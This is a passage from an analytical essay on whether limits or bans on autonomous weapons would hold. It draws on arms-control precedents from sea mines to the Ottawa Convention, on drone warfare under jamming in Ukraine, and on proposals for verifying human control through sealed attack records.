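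The charge is therefore fair as a description of the talks, but not of limits in general. A limit adds something if it forbids an attack that existing law allows. Suppose an enemy armoured brigade must cross a river tonight, and the defenders do not know which bridge it will use. Civilians have left the valley. The bridge the brigade is about to cross becomes a military objective, and destroying it would keep the brigade on the far bank.

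The commander sends a loitering munition to patrol the river and destroy any bridge that a column of tanks approaches. The weapon falls within the definition that the Geneva group adopted because she has named a category of target, not a particular bridge. Existing law may well permit the attack, since the valley is empty, the tanks show which bridge matters, and stopping the brigade is a definite military advantage. A rule limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature would forbid it anyway, because no ordinary road bridge is military by nature. The commander could still send the munition after the tanks, or have a person watch the river by video and choose the bridge.

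The rule puts her at a disadvantage, since destroying one bridge might stop a brigade that a few munitions could only damage. The reason for the rule is that the assumption built into the munition, that a column near a bridge is about to cross, can be wrong. If the column has only stopped to refuel, the munition would destroy the bridge for nothing. As with limits on area and duration, how much the rule adds to existing law depends on whether one reads that law as the ICRC does or as Sari does.

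### Whether existing law is enough

People who want no new rules can use this example to argue their side. If the laws of war already forbid an attack, a new rule against it is unnecessary. If they permit it, the target is military and the expected civilian harm is not excessive, so forbidding it hampers an army and protects hardly anyone. Worse, the army may use something more destructive instead. An artillery barrage on the brigade could damage the valley more than losing a bridge would.

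This reasoning would be hard to answer if commanders always knew which attacks were lawful, but they often do not, particularly when they launch a weapon before knowing what it will strike. A simple limit rules out some lawful attacks in order to prevent unlawful ones that commanders would have mistaken for lawful. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common such mistakes are. It probably is when the targets are lorries on a road that civilians also use, but it may not be in an evacuated valley.

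Defenders of existing law also point to legal review, which can stop a weapon without a new treaty. Anderson and Waxman mention that US Defense Department lawyers rejected proposed blinding laser weapons in the 1990s. That example shows reviews can work, but states also banned those lasers by treaty in 1995. A review binds only the country that carries it out, so another country's lawyers may approve the same weapon.

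Existing law is also less fixed than the argument assumes. *The law of targeting's mechanisation and objectivisation*, a chapter published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes the rules on targeting as open to interpretation and dependent on context. Compliance is usually judged by what a "reasonable commander" would do, which leaves commanders considerable discretion. The chapter also finds that military AI is changing the law. If enough armies come to treat a searching drone's match as sufficient verification, a reasonable commander may be one who trusts the match, and the present rules would then give less protection than they do now.

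Anderson (2017) questioned the urgency of a treaty on autonomous weapons. He argued that they were still hypothetical, whereas cyber-weapons were spreading and had already been used. Yet states showed little interest in a treaty on cyber-weapons. That neglect is a poor reason to neglect autonomous weapons too. His claim that autonomous weapons were hypothetical has also become weaker, since the ICRC now describes weapons with increasingly autonomous functions as a fact of contemporary conflicts.

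The complaint that limits would hamper useful weapons deserves more attention, but it applies to some weapons more than others. The ICRC's proposals would leave room for the swarm defence that worried General Murray. Attacking drones are military by nature, and the ICRC asks for human supervision only "to the maximum extent feasible". The 2024 submission adds that states could exempt a weapon from the restrictions whenever its operators are not using its autonomous mode.

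The ICRC's limits would mainly hinder attacks like Alpha's search for supply lorries, and strikes on depots and bridges behind the front. An army that expects to win by cutting its enemy's supplies would give up a lot under these limits, so it would have little reason to accept them unless it believed that the enemy would keep to them too.

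## What earlier weapons agreements show

Navies faced a similar choice over submarines between the world wars. Submarines hurt an enemy most by sinking the merchant ships that supplied it, and governments agreed on a rule that would have removed most of that advantage. No major naval power kept to the rule in the Second World War. Some other agreements have fared better, including both limits on how armed forces use a weapon and complete bans.

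### Limits at sea

The eighth Hague Convention of 1907, one of the oldest weapons limits, restricted automatic contact mines, which explode without an operator when a ship touches them. Navies could lay drifting mines only if the mines became harmless within an hour after the navy lost control of them, and anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose. Navies could still lay anchored mines in huge numbers and leave them live until the war ended.

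The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines applied only if every country at war had joined it. Russia had not, so the convention's legal force in the First World War was doubtful from the start, and both sides mined wide stretches of the North Sea. The rules mentioned only contact mines, and in 1939 Germany began laying magnetic mines, which a steel hull sets off without touching them. Navies gave up little by following the rule that drifting mines must become harmless within an hour of leaving their layer's control, since a drifting mine also threatens the side that laid it. The rule was also practical because the manufacturer builds the mechanism into the mine, so nobody has to decide during a battle whether to obey.

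Submarine captains had to follow the rule on sinking merchant ships in every attack. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, traces the rule to the Washington naval conference of 1922. The American delegate Elihu Root proposed there that a submarine must order a merchant ship to stop, search it, and put everyone aboard in safety before sinking it. If the submarine could not do this, it had to let the ship go. The American delegation received about 400,000 letters and telegrams asking for restraints on submarines and 4,000 opposing them. Delegates could already see that the rule was impractical, and the treaty never entered into force.

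Britain asked for a complete ban on submarines in 1930. Japan and others refused, so the conference returned to Root's rule, and the London protocol of 1936 repeated it. More states joined the protocol, including Germany. But complying was dangerous because a submarine survives by staying out of sight. A captain had to surface beside a ship that might carry a gun or radio for help, then get its crew and passengers to safety, though the submarine had no room for them.

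After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and then its navy, had broken the protocol by having neutral ships sunk without warning. It did not convict him over armed British merchant ships, which had by then become part of Britain's naval defences. The tribunal sentenced him to ten years for other crimes but did not punish him for the breaches it found, because Britain had ordered its own forces to sink ships on sight in the Skagerrak and the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan from its first day in the war.

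Watts cites the American military lawyer Hays Parks, who considered the submarine rule disingenuous because Britain, whose surface fleet was threatened by submarines, was using a humanitarian rule to get what it could not get through arms control. A limit on autonomous weapons could provoke the same suspicion if it hampered mainly the side with fewer soldiers. The closest parallel to the submarine rule is a requirement that a person always be able to call off a drone, because an operator whose link is jammed can comply only by giving up the attack. A rule allowing autonomous weapons to attack only tanks and radars would hinder each attack much less, but it might fail as the submarine rule did when Britain armed its merchant ships and it was no longer clear which ships the rule protected.

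Scharre and Lamberth group attempts to limit aerial bombing with these failures. Early in the Second World War, Hitler avoided ordering attacks on British cities because he feared Britain would respond in kind. Then German bombers hit central London at night by mistake, Britain retaliated, and the restraint ended. A mistaken strike by an autonomous weapon could end an unwritten understanding in the same way.

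### Limits on incendiary weapons

Protocol III of the CCW, agreed in 1980, limits the use of napalm and other incendiary weapons. Some states had wanted a ban, and Britain had proposed one as early as the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934. The protocol forbids attacking a target inside a concentration of civilians with incendiaries dropped from the air. It allows ground-launched incendiaries against such a target if the target is clearly separated from the civilians and the attacker takes precautions. It does not protect soldiers, which Watts reads as a sign that states still thought the weapons effective, since flame reaches people in bunkers and caves whom few other weapons can.

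The protocol's distinction between incendiary weapons delivered from the air and those fired from the ground makes little sense to people living near the target. Its definition also covers only munitions designed primarily to burn, so it leaves out white phosphorus shells made to produce smoke, which also cause severe burns. When the United States joined the protocol in 2009, it reserved the right to use incendiaries among civilians if it judged that they would cause less harm than the alternatives. A government could attach the same reservation to a limit on autonomous weapons, citing their precision, and the limit would then depend on that government's own estimate in each case.

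Armies seem to use incendiaries less than they did in the Vietnam War. It is hard to say how much the protocol contributed, because guided bombs also made burning whole areas less useful.

### Gas and blinding lasers

States agreed in 1899 not to use projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, and Germany avoided breaking the wording in 1915 by releasing gas from canisters. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade all use of gas in war but let governments make and store it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would stop binding them if an enemy broke it, which turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first.

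The ban on gas worked between enemies who could both retaliate. Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas during the Second World War, but never used it against a power that could retaliate with gas. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s although both countries had joined the protocol, and decades later Bashar al-Assad used gas against his own people without fear of reprisal. Watts thinks states gave up gas easily because it had gained them little in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth think it was more useful, since even the threat of gas makes enemy troops fight in masks, which slows them down and worsens their aim. In their view, most states decided that this advantage did not outweigh the suffering and the risk of retaliation.

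The ban on using chemical weapons worked partly because countries kept stockpiles and could threaten to retaliate in kind. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 then prohibited the stockpiles as well and added inspections. A ban on developing anti-personnel autonomous weapons would likewise weaken the threat of retaliation in kind.

Campaigners cite the ban on blinding lasers more often than any other precedent, because states adopted it before any army had fielded the weapon. States argued for more than a decade before adopting it. They rejected a Swedish proposal in the original CCW talks, and two more Swedish attempts failed in 1988, according to a US legal memorandum reproduced in the ICRC's casebook. The United States resisted until 1995, when its army had at least ten laser weapons in development. The protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness,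 so armies may still use lasers to find ranges, guide bombs or dazzle an enemy temporarily. By 2015 it had 104 parties, including most of the major military powers.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written with Harvard's human rights clinic, presented the ban on blinding lasers as a model for autonomous weapons. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, replied on the legal website Lawfare that the report had missed crucial distinctions between the two cases (*Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, 2015). The cases differ greatly on the conditions for a successful ban that she had set out in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015). She argued that bans are more likely to succeed against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate, have little military use, and are not the only means of doing something important.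 A narrow, clear definition also helps.

Blinding lasers met nearly all of these conditions. They caused a horrifying injury, a dazzler could achieve much the same effect in battle, and they could be defined in one sentence. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, include the only guns fast enough to protect a ship from some missiles, and an autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a piloted one.

Her objection is decisive against using the laser precedent to support a complete ban. It is weaker against a narrower ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, because armies could use piloted drones instead. However, the enemy can jam piloted drones, a weakness that dazzlers did not have as a substitute for blinding lasers.

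An article on the legal website Just Security criticises the laser ban, arguing that a rule against one technology rests on assumptions that can go out of date, such as the belief that blindness is untreatable. That criticism partly applies to any rule that names machine learning or a particular type of sensor, but it matters less for a rule about whether the target is a person.

### Mines, limited and then banned

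Anti-personnel mines are the closest precedent for autonomous weapons. A person's body sets them off with no operator present, and states have tried both restricting and banning them.

Delegates drafted the CCW's first mines protocol in 1980 with little argument. Watts explains that its rules on marking and recording minefields came largely from instructions armies already gave their soldiers. The 1996 amendment added numerical standards for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft, artillery or rockets. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a back-up feature that disables it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

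An army may lay anti-personnel mines without these features by hand, but only in a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor. Under the protocol, these requirements don't apply if enemy action makes them impossible to meet, which is likely on any moving front.

The Geneva draft on autonomous weapons left out figures like these. An engineer can test a mine against them before it enters service, and a deminer who finds a live mine five years later has evidence that something went wrong. But they don't protect a farmer who walks into the minefield in the second week, while the mines are still active.

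The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea all joined the 1996 protocol restricting landmines, but none has joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, uses the protocol and other examples to argue that the United States, China and Russia would be more likely to comply with limits on autonomous weapons than with a ban.

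The membership supports that argument, but Russia's conduct does not. According to the Ukrainian foreign ministry, Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2014. By February 2026 Ukraine's mine-action authorities reported that about 132,000 square kilometres, more than a fifth of the country, might be contaminated by mines and other explosives. An army laying mines on that scale is unlikely to have fenced and monitored them all. Watts had doubted the limits in 2015 for another reason, that the CCW's mines protocols seemed to add very little to what careful observance of the principle of distinction already required.

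The governments that found the limits too weak negotiated the Ottawa Convention separately, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. It forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, including self-destructing ones that meet the 1996 figures. The United States wanted exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when the others refused. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total, and that 32 have cleared every known minefield on their territory. It adds that even the major powers outside the treaty largely avoided using the mines for years.

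The mine ban's clearest advantage over the limits was that it required armies to destroy their stockpiles, so an army that wanted to use mines again would first have to buy or make more. A ban on some drones would have the same advantage only if the forbidden drones had different hardware from the permitted ones.

The Mine Ban Treaty has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026, all citing the threat from Russia. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls these the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The treaty had 166 members before they left, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025). That leaves 161, although Global Rift counted 162 in December 2026,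 so another state may have joined since.

Ukraine, also a member, says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, which the convention does not allow. A speaker at a UNIDIR press conference on the Landmine Monitor (2025) explained that the promise never to use mines "under any circumstances" clearly covers armed conflict, and that members cannot exempt themselves unilaterally. A member may leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when that period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. The five countries that left were at peace, so they could leave lawfully. In November 2024 the United States decided to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, which Ukraine was bound not to accept.

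Only five of 166 members have left the mine ban, but all five border Russia and have more use for mines than most of the members that stayed. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed, so the threat from Russia does not fully explain the departures. Casualty counts are a poor measure of how well the ban is working. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants in 2025, the most since 2020, but ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the high figure mainly to Syria and to the civil war in Myanmar, which never joined the ban.

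The withdrawals show that members may abandon even an absolute ban once they expect to need the weapon. They also show that a state leaving a ban has to announce it and wait, which gives its neighbours and its own parliament time to object. Navies gave no such notice when they stopped obeying the submarine protocol. Reuters mentioned the withdrawals as part of the difficult setting in which the talks on autonomous weapons resumed in March 2026 (Le Poidevin, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*).

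Mines are an imperfect guide to autonomous weapons for two reasons. First, they kept killing civilians for decades after wars ended, which gave campaigners evidence from hospitals and farms that militaries could not easily dismiss. A drone that destroys itself after an hour leaves no comparable evidence. Second, an inspector can usually tell an anti-personnel mine from an anti-vehicle mine by examining it, for instance by checking how much pressure sets it off, but two physically identical drones may be programmed with different target profiles.

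The law on mines offers a model for the two-tier approach. The Ottawa Convention bans mines that people trigger, while the 1996 protocol still regulates those meant for vehicles. Nobody designed the arrangement as a package, and the two treaties have different members. But it has lasted for more than 25 years, and most governments have accepted a rule that depends on whether the target is a person or a vehicle.

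### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and then act much like mines. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, describes the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions as inspired by the Ottawa Convention. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, count 111 member states. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons openly in their war. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave.

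Wan and colleagues argue that the convention has nonetheless done real damage to the reputations of countries that use the weapon. That may be so, but the prospect of such damage did not stop Russia or Ukraine, neither of which had joined, from using it. The convention has restrained its members, but few of them were fighting the kind of war in which they would have wanted the weapon.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions is an awkward model for banning autonomous weapons because it exempts certain munitions whose submunitions find their own targets. The drafters were worried about weapons that scatter explosives blindly, so they treated this ability as a safeguard. A complete ban on autonomous weapons would outlaw munitions that the convention's members accepted for that reason.

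### What research says predicts success

Scharre and Lamberth group the causes of success into desirability and feasibility. An agreement is desirable to states if they find the weapon more horrible than useful and would rather nobody have it than keep it themselves. It is feasible if the rule is clear, armies can obey it in practice, each side can see whether the other is obeying, and few countries need to take part. They count an agreement as successful only if it changes what states do, however many sign it.

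Watts looks mainly at the weapon itself. He finds that states resist regulating weapons that are effective, already widely deployed or likely to upset the balance of power. They are more willing to regulate weapons that cause wounds doctors cannot treat in the usual way, or that have become notorious. The record on regulating new weapons is mixed. He also finds that states have sometimes accepted limits on using a widely deployed weapon but have resisted banning it, at least for a long time, which bears directly on autonomous weapons.

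Watts, Crootof, and Scharre and Lamberth all treat a weapon's military value as the main factor in whether a ban holds. The medieval church's ban on the crossbow failed within decades because the crossbow was effective. Serrated German bayonets disappeared during the First World War because they added little to an ordinary blade and French and British troops reportedly tortured soldiers captured with them.

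Checking compliance also matters, but it does not always require formal inspection. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms-control treaties made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Scharre and Lamberth note that the gas protocol had no inspectors either, so a treaty can still work without them. Governments must then be able to see violations for themselves.

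Autonomous weapons that attack objects score very differently on these factors from those that attack people:

| Factor | Effect on an agreement's prospects | Weapons that attack objects | Weapons that attack people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | High value makes states refuse | High, especially against missiles and under jamming | Less proven, but armies short of infantry may want them badly |
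| Deployment | Wide deployment makes a ban harder than limits | In service since 1980 | Few armies admit to having any |
| Injury | Unusual wounds help | Ordinary wounds | Ordinary wounds; people object to how the weapon chooses its victims |
| Effect on the balance of power | Disruptive weapons resist regulation | Cheap munitions threaten expensive radars and armour | Possibly large, if drones can replace soldiers |
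| Notoriety | Public disgust helps | Low | High |
| Clarity of the rule | Simple rules last longer | Poor, since it depends on place, time and type of target | Better, with some hard cases such as weapons that look for rifles |
| Number of countries needed | Fewer is easier | Many, since parts are commercially available | Many, for the same reason |

Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied his own criteria to autonomous weapons as a whole. He found mixed evidence but concluded that, on balance, they were resistant to regulation, mainly because states did not yet know how effective they would be. He thought states were unlikely to agree soon to a treaty on them with meaningful support. That prediction has held for ten years. Fighting under heavy jamming has since given armies a clearer idea of how effective the weapons are, and probably a stronger reason to keep them.

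Scores like these should not decide much by themselves. Watts concedes that politics, timing and personalities may matter more than the weapon, and that campaigners made mines easier to regulate by making them notorious. In 1990, mines would have looked impossible to regulate because they were widely deployed and effective.

### Whether bans have really done better

These cases mostly fit Scharre and Lamberth's finding that complete bans last better than partial limits. But states usually ban weapons they can do without and limit those they cannot, so the comparison is biased against limits. The CCW's ban on fragments that X-rays cannot detect had 115 parties by 2015 and few known problems, but no army is known to have widely deployed weapons that use them. Submarines were so valuable that any rule restricting them was likely to fail.

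Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines or military aircraft might have worked where limits did not. Britain proposed banning submarines, but other navies refused. The choice in 1930 was between a limit and no rule, so although the limit failed, we can learn little from its failure about what a ban would have achieved.

Judgments of success also depend on whether use by states outside an agreement counts. The mine and cluster munition bans have done well if such use is ignored, but neither has restrained the armies fighting in Ukraine. Bans may also look better because most are recent. The mine ban had existed for 25 years before a war made several members want the weapon back.

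Complicated limits can also last, as the detailed nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union did for years. Scharre and Lamberth say these treaties lasted because only two countries had to agree and the rules covered weapons held in peacetime. This gives some reason to hope that limits on what a state may build or how it must test a weapon could last, but much less reason to hope the same for limits on how soldiers use it in combat.

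There are perhaps a dozen modern cases, nearly all chosen by the states concerned, which is not enough to show that bans generally work better than limits. These cases do count against a complete ban on autonomous weapons, since states have seldom given up a weapon that their forces already use and nothing else can replace. The big producers of mines and cluster munitions stayed out of the bans on those weapons, and the major naval powers would probably stay out of this one.

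The bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines are better precedents for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, but they are stronger evidence for acting early than for expecting the ban to hold. States banned blinding lasers before deploying them, but banned mines only after armies had laid hundreds of millions, which is partly why the largest military powers refused to join the mine ban. If drones that hunt people become a normal part of armies' arsenals, campaigners will be trying to ban a weapon already in wide use, as opponents of mines were, but without decades of civilian casualties to cite.

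For autonomous weapons that attack objects, the most promising limits resemble the 1907 requirement that drifting sea mines disarm themselves after a set time. A maximum flight time, a fixed search area and a target library without civilian vehicles can all be built in before launch, so a commander under fire would have to alter the weapon to break the rule. Altering software is easier than rebuilding a mine, so armies would need a reason to leave these limits in place.

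## Whether states would keep to limits, and whether anyone could check

In Ukraine, radio jamming gives both armies a strong reason to hand more of each attack to software. The most common attack weapon there is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter carrying explosives, which a pilot steers by watching its camera feed. The drone flies low and close to enemy jammers as it nears its target, so the link often fails when the pilot needs it most.

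### What jamming has changed

Many drones now carry software that takes over for the final approach. Breaking Defense (2025), summarising a study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts this approach at 100 to 1,000 metres. Without the software, a drone that loses its signal usually crashes without hitting its target.

Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports Bondar's estimate that the software raises the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that an army often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, and that one company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. If a drone costs $500 and the module adds $100, each hit costs about $3,300 without the module at a 15% success rate, and $800 with it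 at 75%. An army in a long war is unlikely to give up that saving.

The estimate deserves some caution because Bondar relied on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and manufacturers have a reason to praise the product. Few drones had the software then, too. She could confirm AI guidance in only 10,000 of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine put on contract in 2024. According to the website Trench Art, large-scale use began in 2025 on short-range FPV drones and in 2026 on fixed-wing drones that strike further behind the front.

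An army could obey even a complete ban on autonomous weapons and keep most of the gain from the software that made its drones several times more effective, because a drone that can only follow the vehicle its pilot marked falls outside the Geneva definition.

Two pressures push armies toward more autonomy. The first is the range of jammers. A pilot can mark a target only while the video link holds, so if the enemy can cut it five kilometres out, software that guides the drone over the last kilometre doesn't help unless the drone can also find the target itself. The second is a shortage of people. Drone pilots have become prime targets, Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* for The New York Times. Mukhina's *One pilot, five bombers* (2026) reports that Ukraine is building autonomy into its drones so that one operator can run several at once.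 The head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre told the Associated Press that AI is "about our survival" (NDTV, *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*).

Armies can also counter jamming while keeping a person in charge. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which makes them much harder to jam or detect, according to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*. They can reach up to 30 kilometres from the front line, according to Arab News' *The age of robotic warfare has arrived*. But Army Technology cites reports that fibre-optic drones fail to hit a target as much as 80% of the time. For longer-range strikes, Ukrainian crews use satellite internet to fly a propeller aircraft called the Zozulia from control rooms that can be anywhere in the country, according to Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s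 highways*. Both methods still need a pilot, so they help less with staffing than with jamming.

So far, software has mostly supplemented the pilot. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (March 2026) described AI in the sector as still mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person approves each strike. Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (September 2026) concluded that the technology cannot yet replace the operator completely. Full automation is closest in defence against other drones, a use that even the ICRC's limits would mostly allow. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Ukraine's deputy defence minister said developers had partly implemented full automation in some devices.

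### Attacks in which no person chose the target

In August 2026 the Stop Killer Robots campaign stated in its briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* that armies are now deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. The evidence for individual attacks varies a lot in quality.

The claim that Kargu-2 drones hunted soldiers by themselves in Libya in 2020 remains doubtful. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied this but acknowledged that Turkish weapons could work that way.

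A report that Ukrainian drones killed autonomously around mid-2024 rests mainly on the word of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), he says that ten drones in "Terminator mode" cut their links near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and struck without human input. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds that the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers reportedly died. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and its official position is that it fields no such systems. A developer has commercial reasons to make the claim, but he would also be admitting to a possible violation of the laws of war, which makes advertising seem a less likely motive.

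In another much-reported Ukrainian case, three drones decided among themselves when to strike a Russian position, according to Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Choosing when to strike is different from choosing the target, so this may not have been an autonomous attack. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* says that Ukrainian forces intercepted a Russian V2U in October 2025 and describes it as a strike drone that selects its own targets. The interception shows at most that Russia had sent such a drone to the front.

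The best-documented case is from Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. A Russian Molniya drone heading for a petrol station hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence that no pilot was flying it:

- The drones that investigators examined in the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- About six drones flew in the group, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
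- Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside, and the one in the drone that killed the three civilians was not encrypted.
- Its memory held images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object it had learned to attack.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The evidence is strong enough to conclude that no person was steering. Bondar had said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that killer robots were not yet on the battlefield, but later called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

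It is less clear whether the Molniya was an autonomous weapon under the Geneva definition. According to Kramer, operators sent it to a particular petrol station, and it picked out its exact target nearby, most likely propane tanks. Russia could argue that its personnel chose the specific target and the software decided only where to hit it. Critics could reply that the drone would have attacked matching tanks wherever it found them, so the personnel had chosen only a category of target. The drone's code might show whether it would have done so, but photographs of the wreckage cannot.

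Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, finds that Russia is moving step by step towards autonomous decisions. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones on one battlefield are plausible within a few years, and worries that the incentives will lead to humans no longer making any decisions about targets.

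### Which limits an army under jamming could bear

Some of the limits that the ICRC and others have proposed would put an army whose radio links keep failing at a greater disadvantage than others would. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Limit | What the army would lose | Pressure to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| A person can always call off the attack | Every attack in which the link fails | Very strong |
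| Only targets that are military by nature | Unpiloted attacks on ordinary supply lorries | Strong |
| No target profiles that represent people | Attacks on infantry whom no pilot can see | Grows as pilots run short |
| A short time limit | Drones that lie in wait | Moderate |
| A fixed search area | Little, if the drone can work out where it is | Weak |
| No change of mission during flight | Almost nothing | Weak |

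An army would abandon a rule requiring human supervision almost at once, unless the rule applied only where supervision is feasible, as the ICRC proposes. With that exception, the rule would not apply in the battles where armies most want autonomous weapons.

It is harder to predict whether states would keep to the limit on targets. Ukrainian crews hunt Russian supply vehicles on the highways of occupied Crimea every day, and at present a person flies the drone. If Russia learned to cut the satellite link, Ukraine would have to leave those vehicles alone or let software find them. Ukraine could much more easily accept a rule that its unpiloted drones may attack only armour, radars and artillery if it had other ways to reach the supply vehicles.

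Both sides also use what Arab News calls "sleeping drones", which wait on the ground for hours until a target appears. Such a drone works much like a mine that can chase its victim. A half-hour limit would end the practice if counted from launch but would hardly affect it if counted from the second takeoff, so negotiators would have to specify which.

Keeping a drone inside a set area is easier than it used to be. Jammers block satellite navigation, which once would have left a drone unable to tell whether it had strayed. The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia followed landmarks by comparing its camera view with stored pictures, and a drone that can find a petrol station that way can also tell when it has reached the edge of a permitted area.

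Armies have a selfish reason to keep people out of a drone's target library. The two sides' positions near the front are often mixed together, and a drone that attacks any human shape will attack its own side's soldiers too. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would also still let a pilot mark a soldier and leave the last stretch of the attack to software. The incentive to break the ban therefore comes mostly from a shortage of pilots. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes Ukraine as running out of soldiers and Russian recruitment as barely keeping up with losses. Both armies may soon feel that incentive strongly.

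### Why inspecting the weapon settles so little

Arms inspectors usually look for objects. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a forbidden Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use this example to show what is missing for AI, since no comparable physical measurement can show what a program will do.

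Gubrud and Altmann (2013) discuss this problem in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the committee that Asaro and Sparrow helped to found. If a weapon finds, tracks and ranks targets but waits for a person's "go", changing a software setting is enough to let it attack without one. Governments could let inspectors read the software, but most would consider that far too intrusive. It would not help much either, because an army could load a different version as soon as the inspectors had left, as Altmann (2024) notes in *Verification Is Possible*.

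A drone's electronics are weak evidence of whether it picks its own targets, because the same chip could serve a drone that does so or one that follows a target marked by a pilot. Ukrainian intelligence took apart a Russian long-range drone with an Nvidia computer inside, but United24 Media's *Russia deploys upgraded Shahed drones with Nvidia AI and Western tech* could report only that the computer was "believed" to allow target recognition and terminal guidance. Controlling the supply would also be hard. Nvidia does not sell these computers in Russia, but Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that resellers have them. Kallenborn mentions hobbyists who have built automatic paintball turrets at home.

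He also points out that a missing component can prove more than one that is present. A drone without a suitable chip almost certainly cannot select targets, and a drone that cannot receive commands almost certainly had no pilot. An army that knows this can hide the lack of a pilot by fitting a cheap radio to every drone.

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easy to check, because inspectors would only have to look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. Altmann thinks this would have been the best rule, but accepts that it is too late, since around 40 countries already have armed drones. If a ban or limit left remotely piloted drones in service, he thinks it would be virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a given weapon could not attack by itself. He reports that an official US commission on AI went further and called arms control of AI-enabled weapons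 technically unverifiable for now, though it also recommended research into ways to verify it.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed to check attacks afterwards instead. Their rule would require a person to select every target of an uncrewed weapon, and the army would have to be able to prove later that someone did. The scheme works like this:

1. The control station records the video that the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander.
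2. A device computes a hash of this record, which is a short code that works as a seal. The same record always gives the same code, and changing a single bit gives a different one.
3. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the code with the time of the command. It also sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which logs the moment of firing.
4. A treaty organisation collects the codes during periodic inspections, while the army keeps the records themselves.
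5. Months later, the organisation asks for the records of particular attacks, at random or because somebody has raised a doubt. It computes the hash again, and if the codes match, nobody has altered the record.

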